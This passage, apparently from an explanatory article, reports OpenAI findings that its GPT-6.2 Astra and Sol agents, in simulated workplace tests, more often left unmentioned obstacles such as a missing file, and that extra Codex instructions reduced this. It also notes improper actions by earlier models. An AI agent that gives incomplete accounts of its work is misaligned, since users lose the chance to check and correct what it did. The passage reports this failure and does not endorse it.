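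OpenAI reported a less dramatic problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Users who don't know a file was missing have no reason to check what the agent did without it, so they can't provide the correction an uncertain agent needs. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, much as explicit instructions changed what agents did about the two Bitcoin addresses.
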